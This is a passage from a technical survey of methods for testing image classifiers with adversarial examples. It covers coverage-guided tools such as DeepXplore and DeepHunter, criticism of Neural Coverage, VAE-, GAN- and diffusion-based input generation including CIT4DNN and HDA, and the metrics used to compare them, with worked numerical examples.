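5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until network j disagrees with the others. Save the picture, record the neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed.
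6. Stop when coverage reaches a chosen level.

From 2,000 MNIST seeds, this found 1,073, 1,968 and 827 disagreements for the three networks.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an AE, because network j may be right and the others wrong, and the lighting rule can move the image far outside any small norm ball. A tester who wants AEs has to project each step back into the ball, as PGD does, and check network j's answer against the seed's label. DeepXplore also misses every mistake that all the networks share, and it has trouble finding disagreements when the networks are too alike. For example, it found none within 1,000 steps between two small networks whose training sets differed by one image.

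Pei and colleagues ran the tool with and without the coverage term on 2,000 MNIST seeds, and repeated this three times:

| Run | Disagreements, λ₂ = 0 | Disagreements, λ₂ = 1 | NC, λ₂ = 0 | NC, λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues think this is worthwhile because the pictures became more diverse. However, they measure diversity as the average distance between a generated picture and its seed. A greater distance means larger changes, which are a drawback when pictures must stay within a small ball around their seeds, and it is weak evidence that the pictures differ from one another.

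*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely come from the part of the search that tries to produce wrong answers. These figures are consistent with that argument.

Later tools changed how the search chooses neurons. DLFuzz works with a single network and offers four fixed strategies, such as preferring neurons with large weights or those close to the threshold. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that no fixed strategy works everywhere. On one large network, DLFuzz did worse than choosing neurons at random. The paper's tool, ADAPT, describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features and learns during the run which features identify the neurons worth targeting. On average, ADAPT raised coverage three times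 as much as five earlier techniques and found six times as many adversarial inputs.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing, which ordinary software testers use to throw large numbers of altered inputs at a program, needs no gradients. DeepHunter, which *RobOT* (2021) describes as fuzzing randomly selected seeds under the criteria of Ma and colleagues, is a well-known version for neural networks. To look for AEs with such a tool:

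1. Run the training data through the network once and record what the coverage measure needs, such as each neuron's range.
2. Fill a queue with correctly classified seeds.
3. Take a picture from the queue and mutate it, for instance by adding noise or changing the brightness.
4. Discard the result if it lies outside the norm ball around the original seed.
5. Run the network. If the label differs from the seed's, save the picture as an AE.
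6. If coverage has risen, add the picture to the queue for further mutation.
7. Return to step 3 until the time runs out.

In step 4, the tester has to measure the distance from the original seed. If the tester measures it from the picture that was last mutated, many small changes can add up to a picture far from the seed. Step 5 applies to every picture in the ball, because an adversarial example may activate no new neurons.

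The fuzzer in *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) omits step 4 because fog, rain and motion blur change a picture by more than a strict norm would allow. The failures it finds are relevant to a driving system, but a tester can't compare their number with the number of AEs that PGD finds within r.

FuzzInsight also shows how unevenly a fuzzer can divide its time among seeds. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of original seeds that led to at least one failure, which a raw count of failures would not show. The share was 64.61% with DeepHunter's seed selection and 6.99% with that of TensorFuzz, another early tool. Their own rule, which spreads the mutations more evenly over the queue, reached 77.58%.

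### Why random changes find few adversarial examples

Random noise flipped the three-pixel seed once in 48 tries, and flips become much rarer with more pixels. In the linear classifier of MNIST digits, noise typically moves the score by 16rw. A seed that PGD could flip with only a tenth of the allowed change needs its score to fall by about 78rw, nearly five times as far. Noise lowers the score that much about once in 1.6 million tries.

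Changing the brightness is hardly better. Adding r to every pixel changes the score by r times the sum of the weights. If the weights have random signs, that sum is typically about 28w, well below what is needed for this seed.

A fuzzer could improve its chances of finding an adversarial example as Square Attack does, by keeping the mutants that bring the network closer to a mistake and mutating them again. A coverage-guided fuzzer instead keeps mutants that activate new neurons, which may not affect the predicted label.

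Small changes to an image also raise neuron coverage only slightly. Pei and colleagues found that an MNIST image activates about 84 of the 268 neurons in one network. Two images of the same digit have 74 activated neurons in common, compared with only 46 for images of different digits. Adding a second image of the same digit raises coverage from 31% to about 35%, while adding an image of another digit raises it to about 45%. A mutant that differs from its seed by at most 0.1 per pixel probably shares even more activated neurons with the seed than a second image of the same digit would. Few mutants then enter the queue, and most attempts start again from an original seed.

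With a fine measure such as k-multisection coverage, almost any mutant early in the run puts some neuron in a new section, so the queue fills with images that are no closer to being misclassified. A tester who has to use a coverage-guided method within a small perturbation ball should therefore choose one that follows gradients and whose objective rewards misclassification.

### Neural Coverage and its critics

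Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage criteria should not count neurons one by one, because the neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are correlated. They list eight requirements for a criterion, including that it should use the continuous outputs without thresholds, account for correlations, need little computation to update and have no settings to tune. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), meets all eight.

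NLC starts from the variance of each neuron's output over the tests, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For each pair of neurons in a layer it adds the covariance, which is large and positive when the two outputs rise and fall together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons i and j|

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues report that fuzzing under NLC exposes more varied errors and produces more natural inputs.

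In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't a proper coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite has exercised the neuron at least as well. Threshold measures can't fall when tests are added, because a neuron that one test has activated stays covered.

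Correlations can make the effect stronger. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give them outputs of (10, 10) and (−10, −10). Both variances and the covariance are 100, so NLC is 400/4 = 100. Adding tests that give (10, −10) and (−10, 10) leaves the variances at 100 but lowers the covariance to zero. NLC then falls to 200/4 = 50, even though the tests now reach all four corners of the layer's output space instead of two.

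Yuan and colleagues proposed updating NLC only when a new test raises it, and ignoring the test otherwise. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come before +5 and −5, the value reaches 100 and stays there. In the reverse order, it starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. In experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

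NLC's dependence on test order matters less for generating tests, because a generator only needs a signal for choosing which mutant to keep. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that NLC remains useful for that. It is a poor basis for comparing the suites of two tools, because a difference of a few per cent could come from the order in which the tests were run.

### What coverage costs to compute

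Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to April 2025, still count the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the open challenges. They also ask for standardised evaluation and better tools. FuzzInsight, from October 2026, provides some of the missing comparison. It combines seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, which makes 84 set-ups. The criteria led to similar levels of coverage but took very different amounts of time:

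| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Average time for a run |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 148 minutes |
| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis version | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | about 19 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 52 hours 29 minutes |

The three fast criteria use a compact summary of the input, such as the outputs of one late layer, instead of monitoring every neuron. Latent space class dispersion compares the tests with the centre of each class in that summary. The Mahalanobis version of surprise coverage uses a distance that accounts for the spread and correlation of the activations. Vekariya and colleagues recommend these three criteria and found that raising one measure tends to raise the others, so a tester needn't track several.

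Inefficient code may explain part of the gap between 19 hours and two hours. Yuan and colleagues found that the released code for earlier criteria looped over neurons one at a time, and that computing coverage took over 80% of the testing time. Rewriting the calculation as matrix operations made it more than 100 times faster. A better implementation might therefore close much of the gap, although neuron-level measures would still need access to more of the network.

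Every set-up in FuzzInsight uses some coverage criterion. Similar results from seven criteria could mean that all seven guide the search equally well, or that the results come mostly from the mutations and the guidance adds little. A run that kept mutants at random would help distinguish these explanations.

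## Generating adversarial examples from a model of the data

Most published distribution-aware tools use a variational autoencoder (VAE) as the second network, which learns what the data look like. The tools differ mainly in what they use the VAE for.

### How a VAE describes a picture

A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called latent features, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a picture. Huang and colleagues compressed the 1,024 pixels of an MNIST digit into 8 latent features, and the 12,288 pixel values of a CelebA face into 32. With so few numbers, the encoder has to keep what varies most between pictures, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, and drop the fine detail.

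For each latent feature, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. During training, the VAE draws a point z at random from these bell curves and decodes it. The loss has two parts:

reconstruction error + Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The reconstruction error falls as the decoded picture gets closer to the original. The KL divergence, the sum over the latent features, is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so minimising it pulls the encodings of the training pictures towards a standard normal distribution. A tester can then draw z from that distribution, decode it, and usually get a plausible new picture.

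A trained VAE offers two measures of how typical a picture is. One is the density of training pictures around its position z in the latent space. The other is the reconstruction probability, for which the decoder has to output a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for every pixel. The tester then computes how probable the original picture x is under those bell curves:

log p(x) = Σᵢ [ −(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / (2sᵢ²) − ln(sᵢ√(2π)) ]

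Despite its name, p is a density and can exceed 1.

Latent density and reconstruction probability can give different results for the same picture. For example, PGD changed the three-pixel seed (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.50, 0.40). Suppose the encoder drops the difference as fine detail, so both pictures have the same z and the same latent density. Suppose also that this z decodes to means of (0.58, 0.42, 0.50), with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each pixel. The squared errors add up to 0.0008 for the seed and 0.0228 for PGD's picture, so log p is 0.022 / 0.02 = 1.1 lower for PGD's picture, which makes it only a third as probable. If all 784 pixels of a digit changed by similar amounts, log p would fall by almost 290. A tool that uses only latent features can therefore miss pixel noise that clearly lowers the reconstruction probability.

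### Filtering out unlikely pictures

Dola and colleagues add the reconstruction probability to the objective of an existing gradient-based tool. They chose DeepXplore, which looks for disagreements between networks while activating idle neurons, and maximise

DeepXplore's objective + λ · p(x)

where λ sets the weight of the new term. For each seed, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Encode the current picture, draw z, and decode it to get a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel.
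2. Compute the reconstruction probability and add it to DeepXplore's objective with weight λ.
3. Take a step up the gradient with respect to the pixels, subject to DeepXplore's rule about realistic changes.
4. If the networks now disagree and the new picture's reconstruction probability is at least α, save the picture, update the coverage and go on to the next seed.
5. Otherwise return to step 1, and give up on the seed after 30 rounds.

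Setting the threshold α requires examples of invalid pictures. For a network that classifies MNIST digits, Dola and colleagues used the clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and for SVHN they used the photographs in CIFAR-10. They computed the reconstruction probability of valid and invalid pictures, tried a range of thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which balances the mistakes of accepting invalid pictures and rejecting valid ones. The F-measure was 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, where 1 is perfect separation. But a threshold that separates digits from clothing may still put a smudged digit on the wrong side, so "valid" in their results means only that a picture passed the threshold.

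They ran DeepXplore with and without the VAE term on 200 seeds from each dataset, for four networks per dataset, and averaged three runs:

| Network | Valid tests, DeepXplore alone | Valid tests, with the VAE term | Minutes, DeepXplore alone | Minutes, with the VAE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 1 | 29 | 104 | 97 |
| MNIST 2 | 3 | 54 | 103 | 74 |
| MNIST 3 | 3 | 56 | 97 | 60 |
| MNIST 4 | 29 | 52 | 47 | 55 |
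| SVHN 1 | 12 | 17 | 65 | 97 |
| SVHN 2 | 9 | 20 | 67 | 98 |
| SVHN 3 | 11 | 21 | 70 | 90 |
| SVHN 4 | 53 | 83 | 131 | 144 |

Dola and colleagues report 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, with the average time per valid test falling from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. These figures don't quite match their table, where the counts give a ratio of 5.3 for MNIST, and dividing total time by total tests gives a fall from 5.6 minutes to 2.2. The improvement is about the same size either way.

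Both versions used the same threshold, so the gain comes from the extra term in the objective, which steers the search towards pictures that will pass the validity check. On the first MNIST network, DeepXplore alone produced 1,832 disagreements, of which only one passed. The large ratio for MNIST depends on three networks like this one, where DeepXplore alone found seven valid tests in 600 attempts. On the fourth MNIST network the ratio was only 1.8. On SVHN, every run with the VAE took longer in total and was worthwhile only because it found more valid tests. The result also depends on λ, for which Dola and colleagues tried a range of values and used the best. A tester with a new network would have to run that search too.

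The pictures this algorithm saves aren't necessarily adversarial examples (AEs), because a picture can have a high reconstruction probability and still be far from its seed. To get AEs, a tester has to add the same projection and label check as with DeepXplore alone.

The extra term also needs gradients, so a fuzzer that alters pictures at random can apply only the threshold, by discarding any mutant whose reconstruction probability is below α. This keeps invalid pictures out of the results but doesn't save the time spent making them. Dola and colleagues leave combining their method with fuzzers and constraint-based tools to future work.

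### Searching among latent features

Other tools change an image's latent features, z, instead of its pixels. They decode the new z and run the network under test on the resulting image. Every candidate image comes from the decoder, which can't produce most kinds of pixel noise.

Suppose a decoder for the three-pixel pictures has one latent feature, brightness, and turns z into (0.6 + 0.1z, 0.4 + 0.1z, 0.5 + 0.1z). The classifier's score is then g = 0.25 + 0.15z, and the label flips when z falls below −1.67. At that point every pixel has changed by 0.167, more than twice the 0.071 that a pixel attack needs, and the picture is well outside a ball of radius 0.1. But if z follows a standard normal distribution, about 4.8% of the pictures are at least this dark. If the dark pictures keep their true label, the latent search has found an error that users would meet regularly. The error PGD finds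 is closer to the seed but may never occur in use.

The simplest way to search is to draw points z at random. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) presents SINVAD, which instead navigates the space of pictures that a VAE can generate. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, follow gradients through a conditional VAE, which also takes the class label as input. The chain rule carries the gradient from the pixels back to the latent features. In the three-pixel example, the gradient of g with respect to z is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the tool would lower z. With a conditional VAE, the tester can hold the class fixed while other features change, but a person may no longer read the picture as that class.

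### CIT4DNN: covering combinations of features

A random sample from a latent space contains many ordinary pictures and very few unusual ones. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) replaces random sampling with combinatorial testing, which software testers use to find faults that appear only under certain combinations of settings. The tool divides each latent feature into intervals of equal probability. It then builds a covering array, a table in which each row assigns one interval to every feature. For any t features, every combination of intervals appears in at least one row. For each row, the tool draws a point z from the assigned intervals and decodes it.

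The array needs far fewer rows than exhaustive testing because t can be much smaller than the number of features. With nine features and 20 intervals each, there are 20⁹, or 512 billion, ways to fill a row. For t = 3, the array only has to contain every combination of intervals for each set of three features. Each set has 20³ = 8,000 combinations, so the array needs at least that many rows. The array depends on the number of features and intervals but not on what the features mean, so testers can reuse it for another dataset. They can also swap its columns to get a new set of tests with almost no computation.

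CIT4DNN can restrict the tests to rare pictures by limiting the distance of z from the origin. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) gives an example with two latent features. If both follow a standard normal distribution, 99% of points lie at distances between 0.100 and 3.255, and 97% lie between 0.174 and 2.898. Choosing the band between 97% and 99% restricts the tests to the two thin rings between these ranges, each containing 1% of the points.

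Suppose a row of the array puts the first feature between −0.67 and 0 and the second between 0.67 and 3.25. Most points in that rectangle are too close to the origin to lie in the outer ring. If a random draw misses the ring, a constraint solver finds a point that satisfies both the intervals and the ring's distance limits, such as (−0.2, 3), which is 3.01 from the origin.

The outer ring holds pictures with unusual features. But the inner ring surrounds the origin, where the density is highest, and its pictures are close to the average. They are rare only because the ring is so small that few random draws land in it. A tester who wants unusual pictures should probably leave out the inner ring, although the published algorithm includes both.

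Dola, McDaniel and colleagues report that CIT4DNN detected 6.5 times as many faults as SINVAD and ran 90 times faster. For rare pictures, it detected 111 times as many faults. They also report nine times as much coverage, but this result is less informative because coverage here means the share of feature combinations that the tests contain, and CIT4DNN is built to include all of them.

The fault counts depend on the test oracle. CIT4DNN generates inputs without seeds, so they have no known labels. It therefore counts a fault when two networks trained on the same data predict different classes. For networks that output a steering angle, the two outputs must have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. As with DeepXplore, this misses mistakes that both networks make and doesn't show which network is wrong. The generated inputs are not AEs in the usual sense, because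 there is no original image for them to resemble.

Guo and colleagues add that methods of this kind often have trouble keeping their pictures meaningful. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN may not expose the network's weaknesses because it looks for rare inputs instead. Both criticisms seem fair for a tool that doesn't use the network to choose its tests. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the testing. A tester of a driving system may want to know how it handles a white lorry against a bright sky, even if that scene is rare, but a reliability estimate would give the picture very little weight.

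### GANs and diffusion models

VAEs tend to produce slightly blurred pictures, which becomes a problem for photographs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids much of the blur by training a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. CIT4DNN needs only a decoder, so it could also use a GAN.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a setting that many GANs offer, called truncation. If w is the latent code of a picture and w̄ is the average code, truncation replaces w with

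w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and smaller values pull it towards the average, which makes pictures more realistic and less varied. CIT4DNN does the opposite when it moves z towards the outer ring.

They built on Mimicry, a tool that looks for pictures near the boundary between two classes. It generates a picture of one class, picks a rival class to which the network also gives some probability, and mixes the rival's latent code into the original's. A binary search finds the smallest share of the rival's code that changes the network's label. The tool keeps the result only if it is similar to the original picture, and people then judge whether it shows a plausible member of its class.

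| Dataset | Accepted by people, ψ = 1 | Accepted by people, ψ = 0.6 | Average difference between accepted pictures, ψ = 1 | The same, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

The last two columns use LPIPS, a distance that compares pictures by the features a trained network extracts from them. Truncation lowered this distance on all three datasets. With 25 pictures per setting, only the rise in acceptance on MNIST is large enough to be meaningful, and even there the tool needed about 23 generated seeds for each accepted failure.

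A simpler search by Merabishvili and colleagues lowers ψ in small steps, without mixing classes, until the network's prediction changes. In one example, people couldn't recognise the digit at ψ = 1 but could at ψ = 0.55, where the network misclassified it. On Fashion-MNIST, this method produced 25 accepted failures from 93 seeds, while mixing without truncation produced 23 from 431. The advantage was smaller on MNIST (19 from 499 seeds, against 11 from 504) and on CIFAR-10 (16 from 266, against 13 from 275).

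Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A tester can search over the starting noise much as over the latent features of a VAE, but each candidate takes more computation. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. It found that VAEs were good enough for simple datasets such as MNIST, while diffusion models produced more valid failures on the detailed photographs of ImageNet.

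### HDA: ranking the seeds

Huang and colleagues object that outlier filters only rule out the worst pictures, and that latent generators ignore changes to individual pixels. Their tool, hierarchical distribution-aware testing (HDA), factors the probability of a picture into how common its latent features are and how likely its exact pixels are given those features. It uses the first factor to choose seeds and a stand-in for the second to choose changes within the norm ball around each seed.

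To estimate how common the latent features are, HDA combines the VAE's encoder with a kernel density estimate. This places a bell curve on every training picture in the latent space and averages their heights:

density(z) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ K(z − μᵢ; σᵢ)

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs for training picture i, and K is the height of a bell curve of width σᵢ. For example, suppose three training pictures lie at 0, 0.5 and 3 on a single latent feature, each with a width of 0.5. The estimated density is 0.47 at z = 0.25, between the two close pictures. It is 0.27 at z = 3, where there is only one picture, and 0.02 at z = 1.75, in the gap between 0.5 and 3.

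The quality of this estimate depends on the encoder. Huang and colleagues measured how well clusters in the latent space matched the true classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.57 for MNIST and 0.59 for Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and roughly 0.01 for SVHN. The four latent features for SVHN therefore seem to contain almost no information about which digit a picture shows. A seed in a dense region of that space may have a common background colour or brightness rather than a common shape.

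To support the estimate, they drew points from it, decoded them and compared the resulting images with the training data. The samples were much closer to the data than points drawn uniformly from the latent space. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though, because it puts most points in empty regions.

HDA also tries to choose seeds that are close to an error. Measuring directly how much of a ball the network misclassifies would use up the budget meant for finding AEs, so HDA predicts vulnerability from the seed alone. It offers two indicators:

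- The largest component of the gradient of the prediction loss at the seed. A steep gradient means that small changes to the pixels can move the scores a long way. This requires white-box access.
- The smallest distance between the network's output for the seed and its output for any picture with a different label, where distance means the largest difference in any class score. A short distance suggests that the network barely separates the two. This requires only the outputs.

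Huang and colleagues compared both indicators with the estimated misclassified share for 1,000 balls per dataset. The strength of the correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient and from 0.56 to 0.79 for the output distance. They used the output distance in their comparisons with other tools.

To select seeds, HDA scales the density and the indicator to the same range, multiplies them, and takes the pictures with the highest products. Because a short output distance means a vulnerable seed, a tester has to invert that indicator first, a step the published procedure leaves out. The product resembles the quantity that matters for reliability, the probability of an input multiplied by the chance that the network gets it wrong. Consider three possible seeds:

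| Seed | Density, scaled | Vulnerability, scaled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

HDA would start with B, although A is more typical and C is easier to break.

Across the five datasets, the selected seeds had 3.5 to 12 times the density of randomly chosen ones and were also more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, if the published logarithms are natural, the typical share of misclassified pictures in a ball rose from about one in a million for random seeds to one in twelve for selected ones. The higher density is almost guaranteed, because the same density estimate both picked the seeds and scored them. The higher vulnerability is better evidence, because it comes from a separate estimate.

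Methods that pick surprising or uncertain inputs did worse than random selection on density. This is expected, because pictures that confuse a network are often unusual.

One weakness of the ranking is that it does not require variety, so the top seeds could all come from one crowded part of the latent space, such as the region of plain, upright 1s. HDA can also assign tests to each seed in proportion to its density, which would concentrate the testing further.

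### HDA: searching within the ball

Once it has a seed, HDA searches for pictures within r of it that the network misclassifies and that look as much like the seed as possible. It maximises

J(x′) + α · L(x, x′) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every pixel i

where J is the prediction loss, which is positive for misclassified pictures, and L is a measure of image quality. In its comparisons with other tools, HDA bases L on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel. The measure gets a negative sign and some scaling, so that a smaller change gives a higher L. The symbol α here is a weight, unrelated to the threshold in Dola and colleagues' algorithm.

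Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are not the true distribution of pictures within the ball. Using the squared error amounts to assuming that each pixel varies independently with the same normally distributed noise, because the log density of such noise is a constant minus a positive multiple of the squared error. This assumption may suit a noisy camera sensor, but it is poor for changes in lighting, which alter many pixels together. Such changes are common, but this measure treats them as very unlikely.

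The search uses a genetic algorithm with two fitness functions:

F₁ = J(x′)

F₂ = J(x′) + α · L(x, x′)

It works like this:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the seed and add a random amount between −r and r to each pixel.
2. Compute F₁ and F₂ for every picture.
3. If the network still classifies most of the pictures correctly, choose parents according to F₁. Otherwise, choose them according to F₂.
4. Combine pairs of parents by exchanging half of their pixels, then change some pixels at random without leaving the ball. Keep the parents in the population as well.
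5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the best F₂ stops improving, or for at most 500 rounds.
6. Return the m pictures with the highest F₂.

HDA switches between the two functions because, with F₂ alone and a high α, the population can settle close to the seed and never reach an error. L is highest for the unchanged seed, which the network classifies correctly, while J usually rises with larger changes.

The three-pixel classifier shows when this happens. Suppose each pixel moves by a distance t towards PGD's corner, and use −g for the loss and −t² for L. Then

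F₂ = −0.25 + 3.5t − αt²

This is highest at t = 1.75/α. The label flips only when t exceeds 0.071, so F₂ leads to an error only if α is below 24.5. With α = 20, the best t is 0.0875 and the picture is an adversarial example. With α = 35, the best t is 0.05, where g is still 0.075 and the label is correct.

If the algorithm switches, it uses F₁ while the network classifies most pictures correctly, which pushes t past 0.071. It then uses F₂ to pull the pictures back towards the seed until most are classified correctly again, and switches back to F₁. The population ends up close to the boundary between the two labels. In a test by Huang and colleagues, the share of AEs in the population fell sharply to zero as α rose under F₂ alone, but stayed at around 60% with switching. Switching also explains why HDA's AEs are hard to see and why the network misclassifies them by a smaller margin than PGD's.

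Anyone implementing the algorithm from its published description should correct two details. Step 6 ranks pictures by F₂ without checking their labels. In the example with α = 35, the correctly classified picture at t = 0.05 has a higher F₂ than any AE, so the tester should discard pictures with a negative J before ranking. The rule for choosing parents also favours worse pictures when every fitness is negative, as often happens at the start. It gives each picture a chance equal to its fitness divided by the total, so pictures with fitness −0.9 and −0.1 get chances of 90% and 10%. Adding a constant that makes all the values positive solves this.

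Working without gradients takes a large number of queries. With a population of 1,000 over 500 rounds, HDA runs the network on up to half a million pictures for each seed, about a hundred times the limit for Square Attack. It uses these queries partly to make each AE less visible, which Square Attack isn't designed to do.

### A cut-off, a source of pictures or a ranking

These tools all claim to respect "the distribution", but they use it in different ways:

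| Approach | Role of the data model | What counts as unlikely | Why the label should still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter of Dola and colleagues | Steers the search and rejects pictures below a cut-off | A picture that the VAE reconstructs badly | No limit on distance; relies on agreement between other networks |
| Latent search | Supplies every picture | Latent features far from the origin | The tester keeps the class fixed or compares networks |
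| HDA | Ranks seeds, with squared error ranking the changes | A seed with few neighbours, or a large change to its pixels | The picture stays in a small norm ball |

A cut-off counts a picture that barely passes the same as the most ordinary one, so the number of valid errors doesn't show how often users would encounter them. Random latent sampling can estimate this frequency. If 48 of 1,000 samples produce errors, the estimated error rate under the model is about 4.8%. CIT4DNN doesn't provide this estimate because it aims to cover unusual combinations instead. HDA prioritizes more probable seeds, but its genetic algorithm searches for the least visible errors around them, so the number it finds is a poor measure of the share of the ball they occupy.

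*DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a whole set of test pictures at once instead of single pictures. It starts with pictures of one class and alters them until the distribution of the set resembles that of another class. The resulting errors are hard for a detector of unusual inputs to catch, because the pictures as a group look like ordinary members of the wrong class. *DistXplore* uses the data distribution as the target of its search, whereas Dola and colleagues use it as a limit. Wang and colleagues also argue that tests that stay close to the training distribution miss valid inputs outside it.

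This argument applies to the filter, the latent generators and HDA, since all of them learn from the training data and rely on future inputs being similar. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to future work. Suppose a postal service trains a digit reader on addresses written in ballpoint pen, and customers later switch to thick markers. The filter may reject the new digits as invalid, and a latent generator may be unable to produce them. HDA would rank them near the bottom, although they are now the most common input. If the service has collected unlabelled pictures from use, it can fit HDA's density estimate to those instead. It may also have to retrain the encoder, which was not trained on strokes that thick.

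## Measuring how strong and how visible a perturbation is

To compare testing methods, we have to measure how often each one makes the network fail, how wrong the network's output is when it fails, and how visible the change to the image is. The usual metrics are easy to compute, but each can rank the worse method first.

### Counting seeds or counting pictures

AE proportion normally means the share of seeds from which a method finds at least one AE. Some papers instead divide the number of AEs by the number of pictures generated, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose methods A and B each generate ten pictures from each of 100 seeds. A finds one AE from each of 60 seeds, while B finds ten AEs from each of 10 seeds. A ranks higher by share of seeds (60% to 10%), but B ranks higher by share of pictures (10% to 6%).

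| Method | Share of seeds | Share of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 10% |

The share of seeds shows how much of the test set a method can break, which is usually what we want to know. The share of pictures depends heavily on which pictures are counted. PGD typically returns only the final picture for each seed, whereas a fuzzer may count every mutant, so the fuzzer's share can be tiny even if it breaks the same seeds.

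Huang and colleagues define AE proportion as a proportion of seeds, but in their discussion they describe it as a proportion of generated test cases. One of their results for coverage-guided testing is 0.0002, which probably has a different denominator from seeds, because with 100 seeds on each of ten networks the smallest average above zero would be 0.001.

Harel-Canada and colleagues score a method by one minus the network's accuracy on the altered pictures. This score also counts pictures that the network already misclassified. If the network gets 10% of the original pictures wrong, a method that changes nothing scores 10%. A tester should therefore remove the misclassified pictures before altering the rest.

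AE proportion counts a seed that barely crosses the decision boundary the same as one the network misclassifies with complete confidence. It also can't distinguish methods that all reach 100%, which often happens on undefended networks.

### How wrong the network is

Prediction loss measures the strength of an adversarial example (AE). It is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. If the scores are probabilities, the loss lies between −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues define the loss on probabilities but report averages above 40 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, which are possible only with unnormalised scores such as logits.

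This matters because the scale of the logits is arbitrary. Suppose the three-pixel classifier has a logit of g for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. At PGD's corner, g is −0.10, so the loss on logits is 0.10 and the loss on probabilities is about 0.05. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 doesn't change any predicted label, but it raises the loss on logits to 100 and the loss on probabilities to almost 1.

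An average margin over several networks can mainly reflect the networks with the largest logits. Huang and colleagues report a mean of 46.5 and a standard deviation of 48.2 for PGD on CelebA, which suggests that this happened. Dividing the margin by the spread of the logits, as AutoAttack's rescaled loss does, would solve the problem.

Averaging over successful attacks alone also distorts comparisons between methods. Suppose one method breaks only the ten easiest seeds, each with a loss of 0.5. Another breaks the same ten with the same loss, and 90 harder seeds with a loss of 0.1. The second method is better, but its average loss is 0.14, compared with 0.5 for the first. To avoid this, a tester can compare the methods on seeds that both of them break, or average over all seeds and include the negative losses of failed attacks.

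### How much the picture has changed

The simplest measures of visibility compare the altered picture with its seed pixel by pixel:

maximum-pixel distance = largest |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all pixels i

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀( MAX / √MSE )

Here n is the number of pixel values, and MAX is the highest value a pixel can take. For smaller changes, MSE is lower and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is higher. In the three-pixel example, where PGD changes every pixel by the same amount, the figures are:

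| Change per pixel | g | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (edge of the ball) | −0.10 | 0.0100 | 20.0 dB |
| 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.0064 | 21.9 dB |
| 0.071 (decision boundary) | 0.00 | 0.0051 | 22.9 dB |

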